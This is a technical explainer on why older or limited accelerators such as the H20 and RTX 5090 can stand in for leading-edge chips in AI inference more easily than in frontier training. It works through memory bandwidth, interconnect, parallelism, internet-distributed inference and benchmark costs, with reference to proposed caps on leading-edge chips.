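# Why weaker hardware substitutes better for AI inference than for frontier training

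## What makes a chip weak, and what it means to substitute for it

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips that carry out many thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company NVIDIA designs most of the leading ones. Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training creates a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its data well. Inference runs the trained model to produce output, such as an answer or code. Frontier training refers to the largest training runs of their day, which produce the most capable models. Pretraining is the first stage of these runs, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data.

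Some proposals for governing AI would limit how many leading-edge accelerators the world may produce. Older accelerators, gaming cards and deliberately limited chips would fall outside such a cap. If factories could make the capped chips only in small numbers and the uncapped ones freely, the cap's effect would depend on which work could move to the uncapped chips. If all of it could move easily, the cap would do little more than raise costs. If inference could move but frontier training could not, the cap would constrain frontier training much more than inference.

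Whether a weaker chip can substitute for a stronger one depends largely on how much data the job has to store and how often that data has to move, so a single figure for the chip's speed is not enough to judge by.

### What the chips compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers that multiply it by large matrices. The entries of these matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. One addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Chipmakers state arithmetic speed in teraFLOPS, or trillions of FLOPs per second.

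A forward pass is one trip through all the layers. It takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, because each weight used on a token requires one multiplication and one addition. (Attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on the tokens before it, adds some more.) Training also needs a backward pass, which starts from the model's error and calculates how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2024) explains why in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3: each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one to carry the error to the layer below and one to find the change in the weights. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, three times as much as inference.

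Synchronizing the chips after the backward pass matters more than that factor of three. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, combine the changes they have computed, and update the weights. For most of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, a batch held 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or some 63 million tokens, and the run needed more than 200,000 steps. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) describes the calculations within a step as parallel but the steps themselves as serial, because every GPU has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin.

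Inference has no backward pass and doesn't change the weights. It has two phases, which strain different parts of a chip. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. The chip can use each weight it fetches from memory on many tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. In decode, the model produces its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip must read from memory again for every new token, and it does little arithmetic with each number it fetches.

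During decode, the chip reads both the model's weights and the KV cache. The cache stores keys and values, which are intermediate results of attention, for every earlier token so that the system doesn't have to compute them again. It grows with each token of the conversation. How fast the chip can read the weights and the cache usually limits how fast it can produce output.

### An example model

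DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because its maker published the design in detail. The model has 671 billion parameters in 61 layers. Its hidden size is 7,168, so each token passes from layer to layer as a list of 7,168 numbers.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In all but its first three layers, a large part of the computation happens in small separate networks called experts. Each of these layers has 256 experts, from which a router picks 8 for each token, plus one more that processes every token. As a result, only 37 billion parameters, about one in eighteen, are active for any given token. A forward pass takes roughly 74 billion FLOP per token and a training pass 222 billion, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One NVIDIA H100, a data-center accelerator, would need more than a century to do that at its peak speed. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a closely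 related chip, and finished in less than two months.

Using only some of the experts for each token reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may need any of them and so all must stay in memory. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts the weights at about 1,250 GB at two bytes each. At one byte each, they would still take about 625 GB.

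The KV cache is small by comparison because the model compresses it. The model stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, or about 70 kilobytes per token across all 61 layers at two bytes per number. A conversation of 128,000 tokens, the model's maximum, takes up about 9 GB. That is modest for one user, but a server that handles hundreds of long conversations needs a separate cache for each.

Newer models are larger. Stratechery uses a trillion-parameter model as its typical case for training in 2026, so figures for DeepSeek-V3 tend to understate what current frontier models require.

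### Four ways for a chip to be weak

A chip can be weak in arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth or interconnect. Engineers can reduce one of these without changing the others.

Advertisements and export rules have tended to stress arithmetic speed, which determines how long a computation takes once the data has arrived. Halving that speed makes prefill and the arithmetic of a training step take about twice as long.

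Memory capacity works more like a threshold, since the weights either fit or they don't. A server also has ordinary main memory, which is large and cheap, but *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI*, a guide that uses Amazon's Trainium chips as its case study, describes it as a staging area. The accelerator has to copy data from there into its own memory, over a comparatively slow connection, before it can compute with it. The usual remedy is to use more chips. Two-byte weights for DeepSeek-V3 would fill 16 or 17 H100s, or about 40 of NVIDIA's top gaming cards, leaving no memory for even one conversation.

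Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory. An H100 can read through all 80 GB of its memory about 42 times a second. If each step of output requires reading most of that memory, the chip can take no more than about 42 steps per second, however fast its arithmetic. Operators group requests together so that each read of the model's weights serves many users.

Interconnect, meaning the links between chips, varies the most. Inside a server, NVIDIA's NVLink carries up to 900 GB per second to and from each H100. PCIe, the general-purpose connection found in most computers, carries 128 GB per second in its current data-center version. Links between servers are slower still, and DeepSeek reports 50 GB per second for the InfiniBand network in its training cluster. A gigabit internet line carries 0.125 GB per second, which is several thousand times slower than NVLink.

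Four NVIDIA products show how far these properties can come apart.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (teraFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Fastest link to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| A100 | 312 | 80 | 2.04 | 600 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 210 | 32 | 1.79 | 128 |

The speeds are peak rates for 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, and real workloads run slower. The H100 runs ordinary dense arithmetic at half the 1,979 teraFLOPS that NVIDIA advertises, because the advertised figure assumes sparsity, a mode that skips some of the zeros in a matrix. The A100 figures come from NVIDIA's (2021) data sheet for the 80 GB version. The first three figures for the RTX 5090, a gaming card, come from NVIDIA's paper on the chip's architecture. NVIDIA's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, confirms that the card has no NVLink, so PCIe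 is its fastest link.

The H20 row is less well sourced. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, user 12150073 asked for the official specifications and was advised to contact the sales team. The numbers here come from a trade press report, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*.

Which of these chips is weakest depends on the workload. The H20, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, has the lowest arithmetic speed in the table, less than a sixth of the H100's. But it has more memory than the H100, reads it faster and has equally fast links, so it is a good chip for decode. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, is 40 percent faster than the H20 at arithmetic but has a third of its memory and a seventh of its link speed. Ranking the chips by arithmetic speed alone would put the RTX 5090 above the H20, which is the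 wrong order for many AI workloads. The A100, an older flagship, is moderately worse than the H100 on everything except memory capacity.

The H100 is no longer the leading edge. Lenovo Press lists the B200, a later NVIDIA data-center chip, at 2,250 teraFLOPS, with 180 GB of memory and 7.7 TB per second of bandwidth, each more than double the H100's figure. The H100 is still convenient for comparison, but a cap that took effect now would target chips well above it and might leave the H100 itself uncapped.

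### How developers split a job

No single chip can hold a model like DeepSeek-V3, let alone train one in a reasonable time. Developers split the work across chips in four main ways, and usually combine several.

The simplest way to divide the work is to run several replicas, complete copies of the model that each process a share of the data. The replicas don't need to communicate during inference, but during training they must merge their updates, normally at every step.

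Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a consecutive group of layers, and tokens pass from one chip to the next. Each chip sends the next only about 14 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 at two bytes per number, but some chips sit idle whenever there aren't enough tokens in progress to keep them all busy.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across several chips, which work on the same multiplication. The chips have to combine their partial results inside every layer, so engineers usually keep the method within a server, where links are fastest.

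Expert parallelism places different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In every layer that has experts, each token travels to the chips that hold the experts the router picked for it, and the results travel back.

All four appear in DeepSeek's account of its systems. For training, the company divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages, spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and ran replicas side by side. It worked to save memory so that it could train without tensor parallelism, which it considered high in overhead. For inference, it uses four-way tensor parallelism in the attention part of the model. It also runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, with at least 32 GPUs for prefill and 320 for decode.

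Inference, like training, can need a cluster, although people often assume that one chip is enough. As the last number shows, a large model served efficiently can occupy hundreds of chips that constantly exchange data. But a second group of 320 chips can serve other users without exchanging anything with the first, whereas groups of chips training the same model must exchange data with each other.

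### The substitution ratio

How well one chip replaces another depends on the task. The substitution ratio is the amount of weaker hardware, measured in chips or cost, needed to match one unit of leading-edge hardware on a given task. If a job that takes *N* leading-edge chips would take *M* weaker ones to finish in the same time, the ratio is *M*/*N*, and a ratio of 1 means the weaker chip is a perfect substitute.

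If only one property limited a job, the figures in the table suggest that replacing one H100 would take about 1.9 RTX 5090s for memory bandwidth, 2.5 for memory capacity, 4.7 for arithmetic, and 7 for link speed. The range is wider for the H20, from 6.7 for arithmetic down to a little over 0.8 for bandwidth, where the H20 is better than the H100. These ratios are only rough guides, because real jobs run into several limits in turn. It is also far from certain that seven slow links can do the work of one fast link, since using more chips means more partners to exchange data with.

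Cost is a second and often more useful measure of how well one chip substitutes for another. In April 2026 benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by NVIDIA, running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B cost about 9 cents per million tokens on the H100 and about 2 cents on the B200. The H100 was therefore about 4.5 times as expensive per token on this task, although the B200's peak arithmetic rate is only 2.3 times as high. The exact cost ratio is somewhat uncertain because the two systems ran different software at slightly different speeds per user, and NVIDIA has an interest in selling the newer chip.

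The ratio also helps separate the question of whether weaker hardware can do a job from whether using it is practical. Almost any computer can do almost any computation, given enough storage and time. An RTX 5090 running at peak speed could do the arithmetic of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about 500 years, ignoring the fact that the model does not fit into its memory. In practice, weaker hardware is a substitute only if it can finish the job in time for the buyer to use the result, at a price the buyer will pay.

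The price of the chips is only part of that. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and an RTX 5090 gaming card draws 575. Matching one H100 on arithmetic would take 4.7 of the gaming cards, which would draw about 2,700 watts, nearly four times the power. Matching it on memory bandwidth would take only about one and a half times the power. Based on electricity alone, the gaming card is therefore a tolerable substitute for work limited by memory bandwidth but a poor one for work limited by arithmetic.

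Chips can be scarce even when no cap applies to them. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* relayed a leaked factory notice that NVIDIA would no longer make the card. A second leaker added that the silicon would now go only into data-center and professional products. NVIDIA had confirmed neither claim. If the report is right, the strongest consumer card has become scarce without a cap because NVIDIA earns more from the same silicon in other products. A cap on leading-edge chips would push more buyers towards the remaining chips and could raise their prices. Higher prices would raise the substitution ratio in cost, even if the ratio in chips stayed the same.

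### The thesis

If the thesis is right, the ratio should stay roughly level as an inference job grows but rise as a single training run grows.

Suppose a company can run inference for a million users on either 1,000 leading-edge chips or 3,000 weaker ones. To serve ten million users, it runs ten times as many replicas of the model, which takes 10,000 leading-edge chips or 30,000 weaker ones. Using three times as many chips may be expensive, but the ratio doesn't grow with the number of users, because new replicas add no work for the existing ones.

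A training run does not divide up in this way, because it produces a single model. To finish a larger run in the same time, a developer has to add more chips to the same sequence of steps. Each added replica leaves less of the batch for the others to process, which shortens the arithmetic in each step but not the exchange of updates at the end. With slow links, the exchange takes up most of the step at a smaller number of chips, and beyond that point extra chips help less and less. Small memories make this worse, because the model has to span more chips and therefore more links. The ratio may stop being meaningful at some size of run, because no number of weaker chips would finish it on time.

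Stratechery reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. It argues that China, despite lacking leading-edge chips, has everything it needs for AI agents that work without a human waiting for the answer, and that computing power for training remains the difficulty. This is an analyst's judgment about where the industry is going, and Stratechery gives no measurements to support it.

In the thesis, "level" means level as the number of users grows. When the model grows, each replica needs more chips and more traffic between them, and the ratio for inference can rise too. The contrast with training would weaken if replicas outgrew what slow links can support, or if developers found ways to train with far fewer exchanges, so that weak links no longer held a large run back.

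## Why inference can be split across modest chips

A chatbot with a million users has a large workload, but it consists of separate conversations that separate replicas of the model can handle. Each replica may need more memory than any modest chip has, but several chips can divide the model in a way that requires sending very little data between them.

### Separate replicas for separate users

Replicas serving different requests don't need to communicate while they answer, as Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in their paper on *Parallax*, a system for running models on pooled GPUs. Only text has to travel between a user and a replica. At four bytes per token and 50 tokens per second, an answer uses 200 bytes per second, so an ordinary home internet line could carry thousands of answers at once.

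Replicas don't have to be equally fast either. If one runs on new chips and another on five-year-old chips in a different country, users of the old chips wait longer, but users of the new chips are unaffected. In ordinary training, every replica waits for the slowest one at each step.

Scattered hardware therefore keeps much of its value for inference. Somala's policy essay *Ban the H20* cites an Alibaba Cloud researcher's remark that many of China's claimed 10,000-GPU clusters are really disconnected GPUs in different places. Somala argues that such collections are poorly suited to training frontier models but can still run inference.

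Replicas are independent, with one mild exception. A conversation's KV cache sits on the replica that has been handling it, so the next message should go there too. Any other replica would have to process the whole conversation again or fetch the cache over the network.

### Splitting a model by layers

When a model is too large for one machine, the operator can split it by layers with pipeline parallelism. Each machine keeps the weights and KV cache for its own layers. That includes the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, as long as each machine can hold at least one complete layer. A complete mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSeek-V3 takes about 11 GB at one byte per weight. Each machine sends only the current token's activations to the next, which for DeepSeek-V3 are 7,168 numbers at two bytes each, or about 14 KB.

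The research group Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That is 7.5 million bytes per second, enough for about 520 tokens per second. The number of layers on each machine doesn't affect how much data is sent, so a model twice as deep but equally wide would still send 14 KB per token over each link.

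Delay is a much bigger problem than bandwidth. Suppose eight machines hold the model and a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from one to the next. Generating a token takes seven hops through the machines, plus an eighth to send the chosen token back to the first machine so it can start on the next. Those eight hops take 400 milliseconds, which limits one user to 2.5 tokens per second. Transmitting the 14 KB adds only about 2 milliseconds per hop, so more bandwidth would hardly help this user, and neither would faster chips.

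The machines can work on other conversations in the meantime. About 210 conversations in progress would fill the link, at 520 tokens per second. If each is 4,000 tokens long, their caches take up about 59 GB in total, or a little over 7 GB per machine. Throughput can therefore stay high despite slow links, but only if the machines have enough memory left for the caches after loading the weights. Running more conversations at once doesn't shorten the response time of each one.

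Prime Intellect, a company that pools GPUs from many owners, analyzes the less favorable case in *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025). It assumes that memory limits how many conversations fit and that the machines work one at a time. Lengthening the pipeline then raises total output only if a decode step takes longer than a network hop. Over public networks it usually doesn't, because a step often takes less than 20 milliseconds and a hop between continents takes about 100. The practical rule is to run more replicas, each on as few machines as possible, and Tong and colleagues build the same rule into their scheduler.

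The other ways of dividing a model are much slower over such links. Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange data at every layer, so a 61-layer model with 50 milliseconds per exchange would take at least three seconds to generate a single token. Expert parallelism has much the same problem. These methods need fast links, which operators pay for because tightly connected systems can serve large models more cheaply.

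How much the slow response matters depends on who is waiting. Stratechery argues that an agent running a job overnight can trade speed for cheaper hardware. That is plausible for thousands of unrelated jobs, but a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers would need more than an hour at 2.5 tokens per second. An agent whose every step depends on the last would have to wait that long repeatedly.

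### The speed limit on decode

Because a chip has to read every active weight once for each token, its memory bandwidth puts a ceiling on how fast it can decode for one user:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights.

In a dense model, all the weights are active for every token. Reading the KV cache takes additional time, which lowers the maximum generation speed, especially in long conversations.

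A dense model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB at one byte (8 bits) per parameter. The H100 reads 3,350 GB per second, so its ceiling is about 48 tokens per second. The H20 reads 4,000 GB per second, so its ceiling is about 57 tokens per second. By this calculation, the H20 is 19 percent faster, despite its much slower arithmetic.

Published comparisons give nearly the same figure. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) puts the advantage at over 20 percent. Somala gives 20 percent more tokens per second at peak, and 25 percent less delay between tokens when few users share the chip. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Patel and colleagues wrote before the chip went into mass production and may have projected its speed from the same specifications. Bandwidth also doesn't fully explain the 25 percent cut in delay,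 since the ceiling implies a cut of about 16 percent.

NVIDIA's H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but more and faster memory, according to the think tank IFP. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the upgrade is aimed at decode, raising bandwidth to 4.8 TB per second while leaving arithmetic speed unchanged. The H200's ceiling for the 70-billion-parameter model is about 69 tokens per second.

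These ceilings are for one user. Grouping requests into a batch raises total output with little added delay until arithmetic becomes the limit. At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes to read and two FLOP per token to use, so each user in the batch adds one FLOP per byte read. Prime Intellect divides the H100's arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth and gets a threshold of 295 users. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives 214 FLOP per byte for the H100 NVL, a variant with faster memory and somewhat slower arithmetic.

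| Chip | Ceiling for one user of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits (tokens per second) | Users per batch before arithmetic becomes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 48 | 295 |
| A100 | 29 | 153 |
| H20 | 57 | 37 |
| RTX 5090 | 26, split by layers over three cards | 117 |

The A100's ceiling is 61 percent of the H100's, although its arithmetic speed is only 32 percent. That fits Somala's estimate that a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70 percent of current inference performance.

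The last column shows that the H20 loses its advantage at about 44 users per batch. Beyond that, the H100 gets through the weights faster, and in very large batches its lead approaches the 6.7-fold difference in arithmetic speed. Memory limits whether a service can reach such batches, because every user needs a cache. Prime Intellect calculates that an 80 GB chip running Llama-2 13B, an older Meta model with an uncompressed cache, has room for only 15 conversations of 4,096 tokens. A 40 GB chip has room for three, because the weights take up most of its memory.

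Newer models have smaller caches, but compressing the cache can require more arithmetic. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer StepFun, compares theoretical decoding costs on several chips. The H20 is the cheapest for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, while the H800 is the cheapest for DeepSeek-V3, because the two models need different amounts of arithmetic. With 8,000 tokens of context, attention in the Qwen model takes about 32 FLOP for each byte of cache it reads, against about 510 in DeepSeek-V3. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast as 16-bit, the H20 can do about 74 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte. The H800, like the H100, can do about 590. A developer who expects to serve a model on weak chips can design it with this ratio in mind. StepFun's own model, for example, needs about 128 FLOP per byte.

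Real chips also fall short of the ceiling by different amounts. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured single-user decode on four NVIDIA chips. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a short context, the L4, a small data-center card with 24 GB of memory, reached 81 percent of its ceiling. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but reached only 27 percent of its ceiling, so it was only about four times as fast. It finished each small operation so quickly that the time the processor took to launch the next one became significant. Recording the whole sequence of operations and replaying it sped up the H100 by 26 percent and the L4 by 3 percent.

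When a fast chip serves one user at a time, its specifications exaggerate its advantage over slower chips. They exaggerate it less in commercial services, which combine requests and so give the chip more work per kernel launch.

### What low-precision weights add

Storing weights in fewer bits makes the model smaller and reduces the data the chip has to read for each token. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, a 24 GB card can hold up to 48 billion parameters, but with no room for the cache or for the scaling factors that 4-bit formats store with the weights. A 32-billion-parameter model fits more comfortably because it takes up about 16 GB and leaves 8 GB free.

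When a model needs several machines, smaller weights also reduce the number of times data must pass between them. DeepSeek-V3 fills about 40 RTX 5090s at two bytes per weight, but would fit on 11 at 4 bits. Neither count includes memory for the cache. Rounding the weights discards information, and how much quality suffers depends on the model and the rounding method.

How much 4-bit weights speed up decoding depends heavily on software. Going from 16 to 4 bits should make it up to four times as fast. On the L4, a token took 62 milliseconds at 16 bits. Chen tried three common software packages at 4 bits. Two cut the time only to 59 and 45 milliseconds, but the third, with code tuned for that generation of chip, cut it to 17. The H100, a former flagship, took 12 milliseconds at 16 bits with its own best software. The modest L4 came close to that, though 4-bit weights could have made the H100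 faster too.

### Inference over the internet

Researchers have tested layer splitting on real and simulated internet links since the early 2020s. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes Petals, a system in which volunteers each hold some of a model's layers. Petals ran Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and BLOOM, an open model (176 billion). *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes BloomBee, an extension of Petals that compresses the network traffic and overlaps it with computation.

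| System and model | Hardware | Links | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, Llama 2 70B | Three 16 GB T4 cards | 1 Gbps, round trip under 5 ms | 2.29 tokens/s for one user |
| Petals, Llama 2 70B | Three 16 GB T4 cards | 100 Mbps, round trip under 5 ms | 2.29 tokens/s for one user |
| Petals, Llama 2 70B | Three 16 GB T4 cards | 100 Mbps, round trip 100 ms | 1.57 tokens/s for one user |
| Petals, BLOOM-176B | 14 mixed GPUs in Europe and North America | 100–1,000 Mbps | 0.83 tokens/s for one user |
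| BloomBee, LLaMA-30B | Three gaming cards | 45 Gbps | 104–117 tokens/s for 32 requests |
| BloomBee, LLaMA-30B | Three gaming cards | 20 Mbps | 67 tokens/s for 32 requests |
| BloomBee, LLaMA-30B | One A100 and two gaming cards in California, New Jersey and Canada | 280–643 Mbps | 108 tokens/s for 32 requests |

In the Petals tests, a tenfold cut in bandwidth did not slow inference for a single user, but the longer delay reduced speed by almost a third. The run across two continents was slow, but still faster than the alternative for owners of such cards, which was to keep the weights in a computer's main memory and copy them to one GPU for every token. That would have given at most 0.18 tokens per second, even with an infinitely fast GPU.

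BloomBee's throughput fell by only around 40 percent on 20 Mbps links, which had less than a two-thousandth of the bandwidth of the fast ones. Each hop carried 416 KB for 32 requests, or 13 KB per token, close to the figure worked out above for DeepSeek-V3. Individual users still got only about two tokens per second. The 20 Mbps test throttled links inside a cluster, so it reproduced the bandwidth of a poor home connection but not necessarily its delay. The run across North America is better evidence of the effect of delay.

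Slow links also rule out some of the techniques that speed up well-connected systems. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. This raised BloomBee's throughput by 12.5 percent on the fastest links, but at 250 Mbps it reduced throughput from 95 to 75 tokens per second because the machines had to send all the predicted tokens over the network.

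Volunteer machines can also disconnect partway through an answer, losing their part of the cache. Petals has the user's computer keep a copy of everything it sent, so a replacement machine can rebuild the lost part. In a test with a smaller BLOOM model, Borzunov and colleagues made one transfer in a thousand fail while the system generated 1,024 tokens. Petals slowed from 10.7 to 7.8 tokens per second, whereas a system that restarted after every failure slowed from 15.5 to 0.5.

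Later projects used stronger hardware and newer models. Tong and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on five RTX 5090 and two RTX 4090 machines in separate data centers, connected over public networks with an average delay of 10 milliseconds. In their most favorable test, the system completed 0.40 requests per second, compared with 0.11 for HexGen, an earlier system for mixed GPUs. The gain came from better placement and routing, so early results such as those of Petals probably understate what pooled consumer cards can do.

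Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes SYNTHETIC-2, the largest of these efforts. Contributors around the world supplied 1,253 GPUs and generated four million reasoning traces, which are worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The scheduler grouped machines by location and capacity and replaced groups in which a machine failed. Because the company didn't control the hardware, it required a proof that each contributor had run the model honestly. Checking a proof cost about a twenty-fifth as much as repeating the inference.

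SYNTHETIC-2 is weaker evidence for consumer hardware than its range of contributors suggests. Servers with eight H100s or H200s each supplied 736 GPUs, 59 percent of the total. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1, is the same size as DeepSeek-V3 and ran on one server with eight H200s or across two servers with eight A100s or H100s each. Gaming cards took part, but smaller models were available for them. The run shows that strangers' machines can jointly serve a very large model, but the release doesn't show how efficiently they do it because it gives no token rates or link speeds.

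### Long prompts

Modest chips fall furthest behind on long prompts because prefill depends on arithmetic speed. For a 32,000-token document, prefill on the 70-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 70 billion × 32,000, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, not counting attention. At peak 16-bit speed, that takes 4.5 seconds on an H100 and 30 seconds on an H20. The H20 then generates a 1,000-token answer in 17.5 seconds, compared with 21 on the H100, but its total time is still 47.5 seconds, compared with 25.5.

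With these figures, the H20 is faster for a single user only if the prompt is less than about four times as long as the answer. If both chips compute in 8 bits, the limit rises to about eight times. Chat and long reasoning often stay below these limits, but summarizing documents and searching code often exceed them. Reusing the cache helps when the same text recurs. For example, an agent that keeps returning to one large codebase needs prefill only for new text, provided the cache is still in memory.

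Long prompts also run into the bandwidth limit that decode avoids. At 14 KB per token, the 32,000-token document sends 459 MB over every link between machines, which takes about a minute at 60 Mbps. Petals reports this effect for BLOOM running on ten RTX 3090s with ten users. Reducing the link speed from 1 Gbps to 100 Mbps slowed token-by-token generation by 10 percent but cut bulk text processing from 131 to 28 tokens per second for each user.

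An operator can instead send prefill to a few chips with fast arithmetic and leave decode to chips with good memory bandwidth. The prefill chips must then send the KV cache to the decode chips. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with about 2,000 tokens of context, *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) puts the cache at about 256 MB, which would take 34 seconds to upload over a home connection. Data centers face the same problem on a larger scale. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured a server with eight H200s processing 32,000-token prompts for MiniMax-M2.5. The server produced cache at about 60 gigabits per second, a thousand times the home connection's upload capacity.

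Some newer models produce far less cache data. In most of their layers, attention covers only a limited stretch of preceding text or uses a fixed-size summary, so the cache for those layers doesn't grow with the prompt. One such model, MiMo-V2-Flash, produced less than 5 gigabits per second in the same test. Moonshot and Tsinghua also studied a trillion-parameter model of this kind, sending only the long prompts to a separate cluster with faster arithmetic. Throughput was 54 percent higher than on a uniform system, but only about 15 percent higher at equal cost. The arrangement needs good links between data centers, but it would let a small stock of strong chips process long prompts for a much larger stock of weak ones.

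Without such help, long prompts push the number of H20s needed to replace one H100 towards 6.7, the ratio of the two chips' arithmetic speeds. That number is large, but it does not change with the number of users.

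## What weaker hardware costs in large-scale inference

A pipeline of modest chips can run a large model, but it responds slowly to each user. The leading providers instead spread one copy of a mixture-of-experts model over dozens of chips with fast links between them. *InferenceX v2*, a SemiAnalysis benchmark report (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek among the companies that do this. If these systems produce tokens at a small fraction of the pipeline's cost, weaker chips are poor substitutes in inference too, and a cap on leading-edge chips would constrain the use of AI as well as its development.

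### Why one model occupies dozens of chips

Large batches lower the cost per token of inference. A dense model on an H100 needs about 295 conversations per batch to keep the arithmetic units busy. DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, R1, need many more because they are mixture-of-experts models that send each token to 8 of a layer's 256 experts, or one in 32. To give every expert 295 tokens at a time, a batch needs about 9,400 conversations. At 4,000 tokens each, their KV caches take up about 2,600 GB, which would fill 33 H100s, not counting the model's weights.

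Operators usually reach such batches through wide expert parallelism, which spreads a layer's experts over many chips. With 256 experts per layer, each chip in an eight-chip server holds 32 of them. Spreading them over 64 chips leaves four per chip and cuts each chip's share of the expert weights from about 80 GB to about 10 GB, at one byte per weight. That frees memory for more caches. The 64 chips also share one copy of the experts instead of keeping a copy in each of eight servers, so each read of an expert's weights serves eight times as many tokens.

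Weaker hardware increases traffic between chips in large-scale inference. In each of DeepSeek-V3's 58 expert layers, data for each output token travels to the token's experts and back, making 116 exchanges per token. If all eight of the token's experts in each layer are on other chips, this creates about 13 MB of traffic per token at two bytes per number, nearly a thousand times the 14 KB that crosses each link in a pipeline.

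Suppose each chip is handling 128 conversations. Over InfiniBand at 50 GB per second, the chips take about 34 milliseconds to exchange the data for one token per conversation, which alone would limit each user to 29 tokens per second. The same exchanges take about 2 milliseconds on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72, rack-scale systems that connect 72 GPUs by NVLink at 900 GB per second in each direction. An ordinary server connects only eight chips by NVLink. Real systems reduce the delay by sending lower-precision numbers and computing during the transfers.

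Providers also run prefill and decode on separate hardware, so that a long prompt doesn't delay other users' next tokens. The cache then has to be sent from one to the other. For an 8,192-token prompt, DeepSeek-V3's cache is about 576 MB, which takes 12 milliseconds to send at 50 GB per second.

### Why the gap widens with speed

Interactivity is the speed at which each user receives output, measured in tokens per second. Providers can raise it by making batches smaller, but then each chip produces less in total. In one setup in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

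A slower chip loses more from this trade. Each decode step has a fixed part, such as reading the weights and waiting for messages, and a part that grows with the number of users. In a hypothetical example, a fast chip takes 4 milliseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds per user, and a slow chip takes twice as long on both parts.

| Tokens per second per user | Time allowed per step (ms) | Users on the fast chip | Users on the slow chip |
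|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 360 | 160 |
| 100 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| 120 | 8.3 | 43 | 1 |
| Above 125 | Under 8 | Up to 40 | None |

Although the slow chip is half as fast, the number needed to replace one fast chip rises from 2.25 to 6 to 43, and then no number of them is enough. Measured costs follow the same pattern. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, H100s cost 15, 23 and 49 times as much per token as a GB300 rack at three increasing speeds. Over that range, the number of requests the H100 system could handle at once fell from about 605 to 8, while the rack's fell from about 3,200 to 577.

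### InferenceX v2

Patel, Quilici and Shan's benchmark used close to 1,000 GPUs, including all six NVIDIA data-center models sold in Western markets over the previous four years. It measured each system's highest total output at every level of interactivity. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, with prompts of about 1,000 or 8,000 random tokens and answers of about 1,000 tokens. Each prompt was new, so no system could save work by reusing a cache. NVIDIA and AMD provided machines and engineering help.

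The comparison used a strong H100 system with wide expert parallelism, separate prefill, and multi-token prediction, in which the model proposes several tokens and checks them in one pass. At 116 tokens per second per user, the GB200 rack still produced up to 98 times as many tokens per GPU as the H100 system, and the GB300 rack up to 100 times as many. The newer systems' advantage per dollar rose from 9.7 times at 40 tokens per second per user to 65 times at 116.

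The lower figure is closer to ordinary use. Patel and colleagues found that companies selling access to R1 through the marketplace OpenRouter typically delivered about 35 tokens per second to each user. The ratio of 100 applies to a premium service that few chat users were buying.

### Links, number formats and newer silicon

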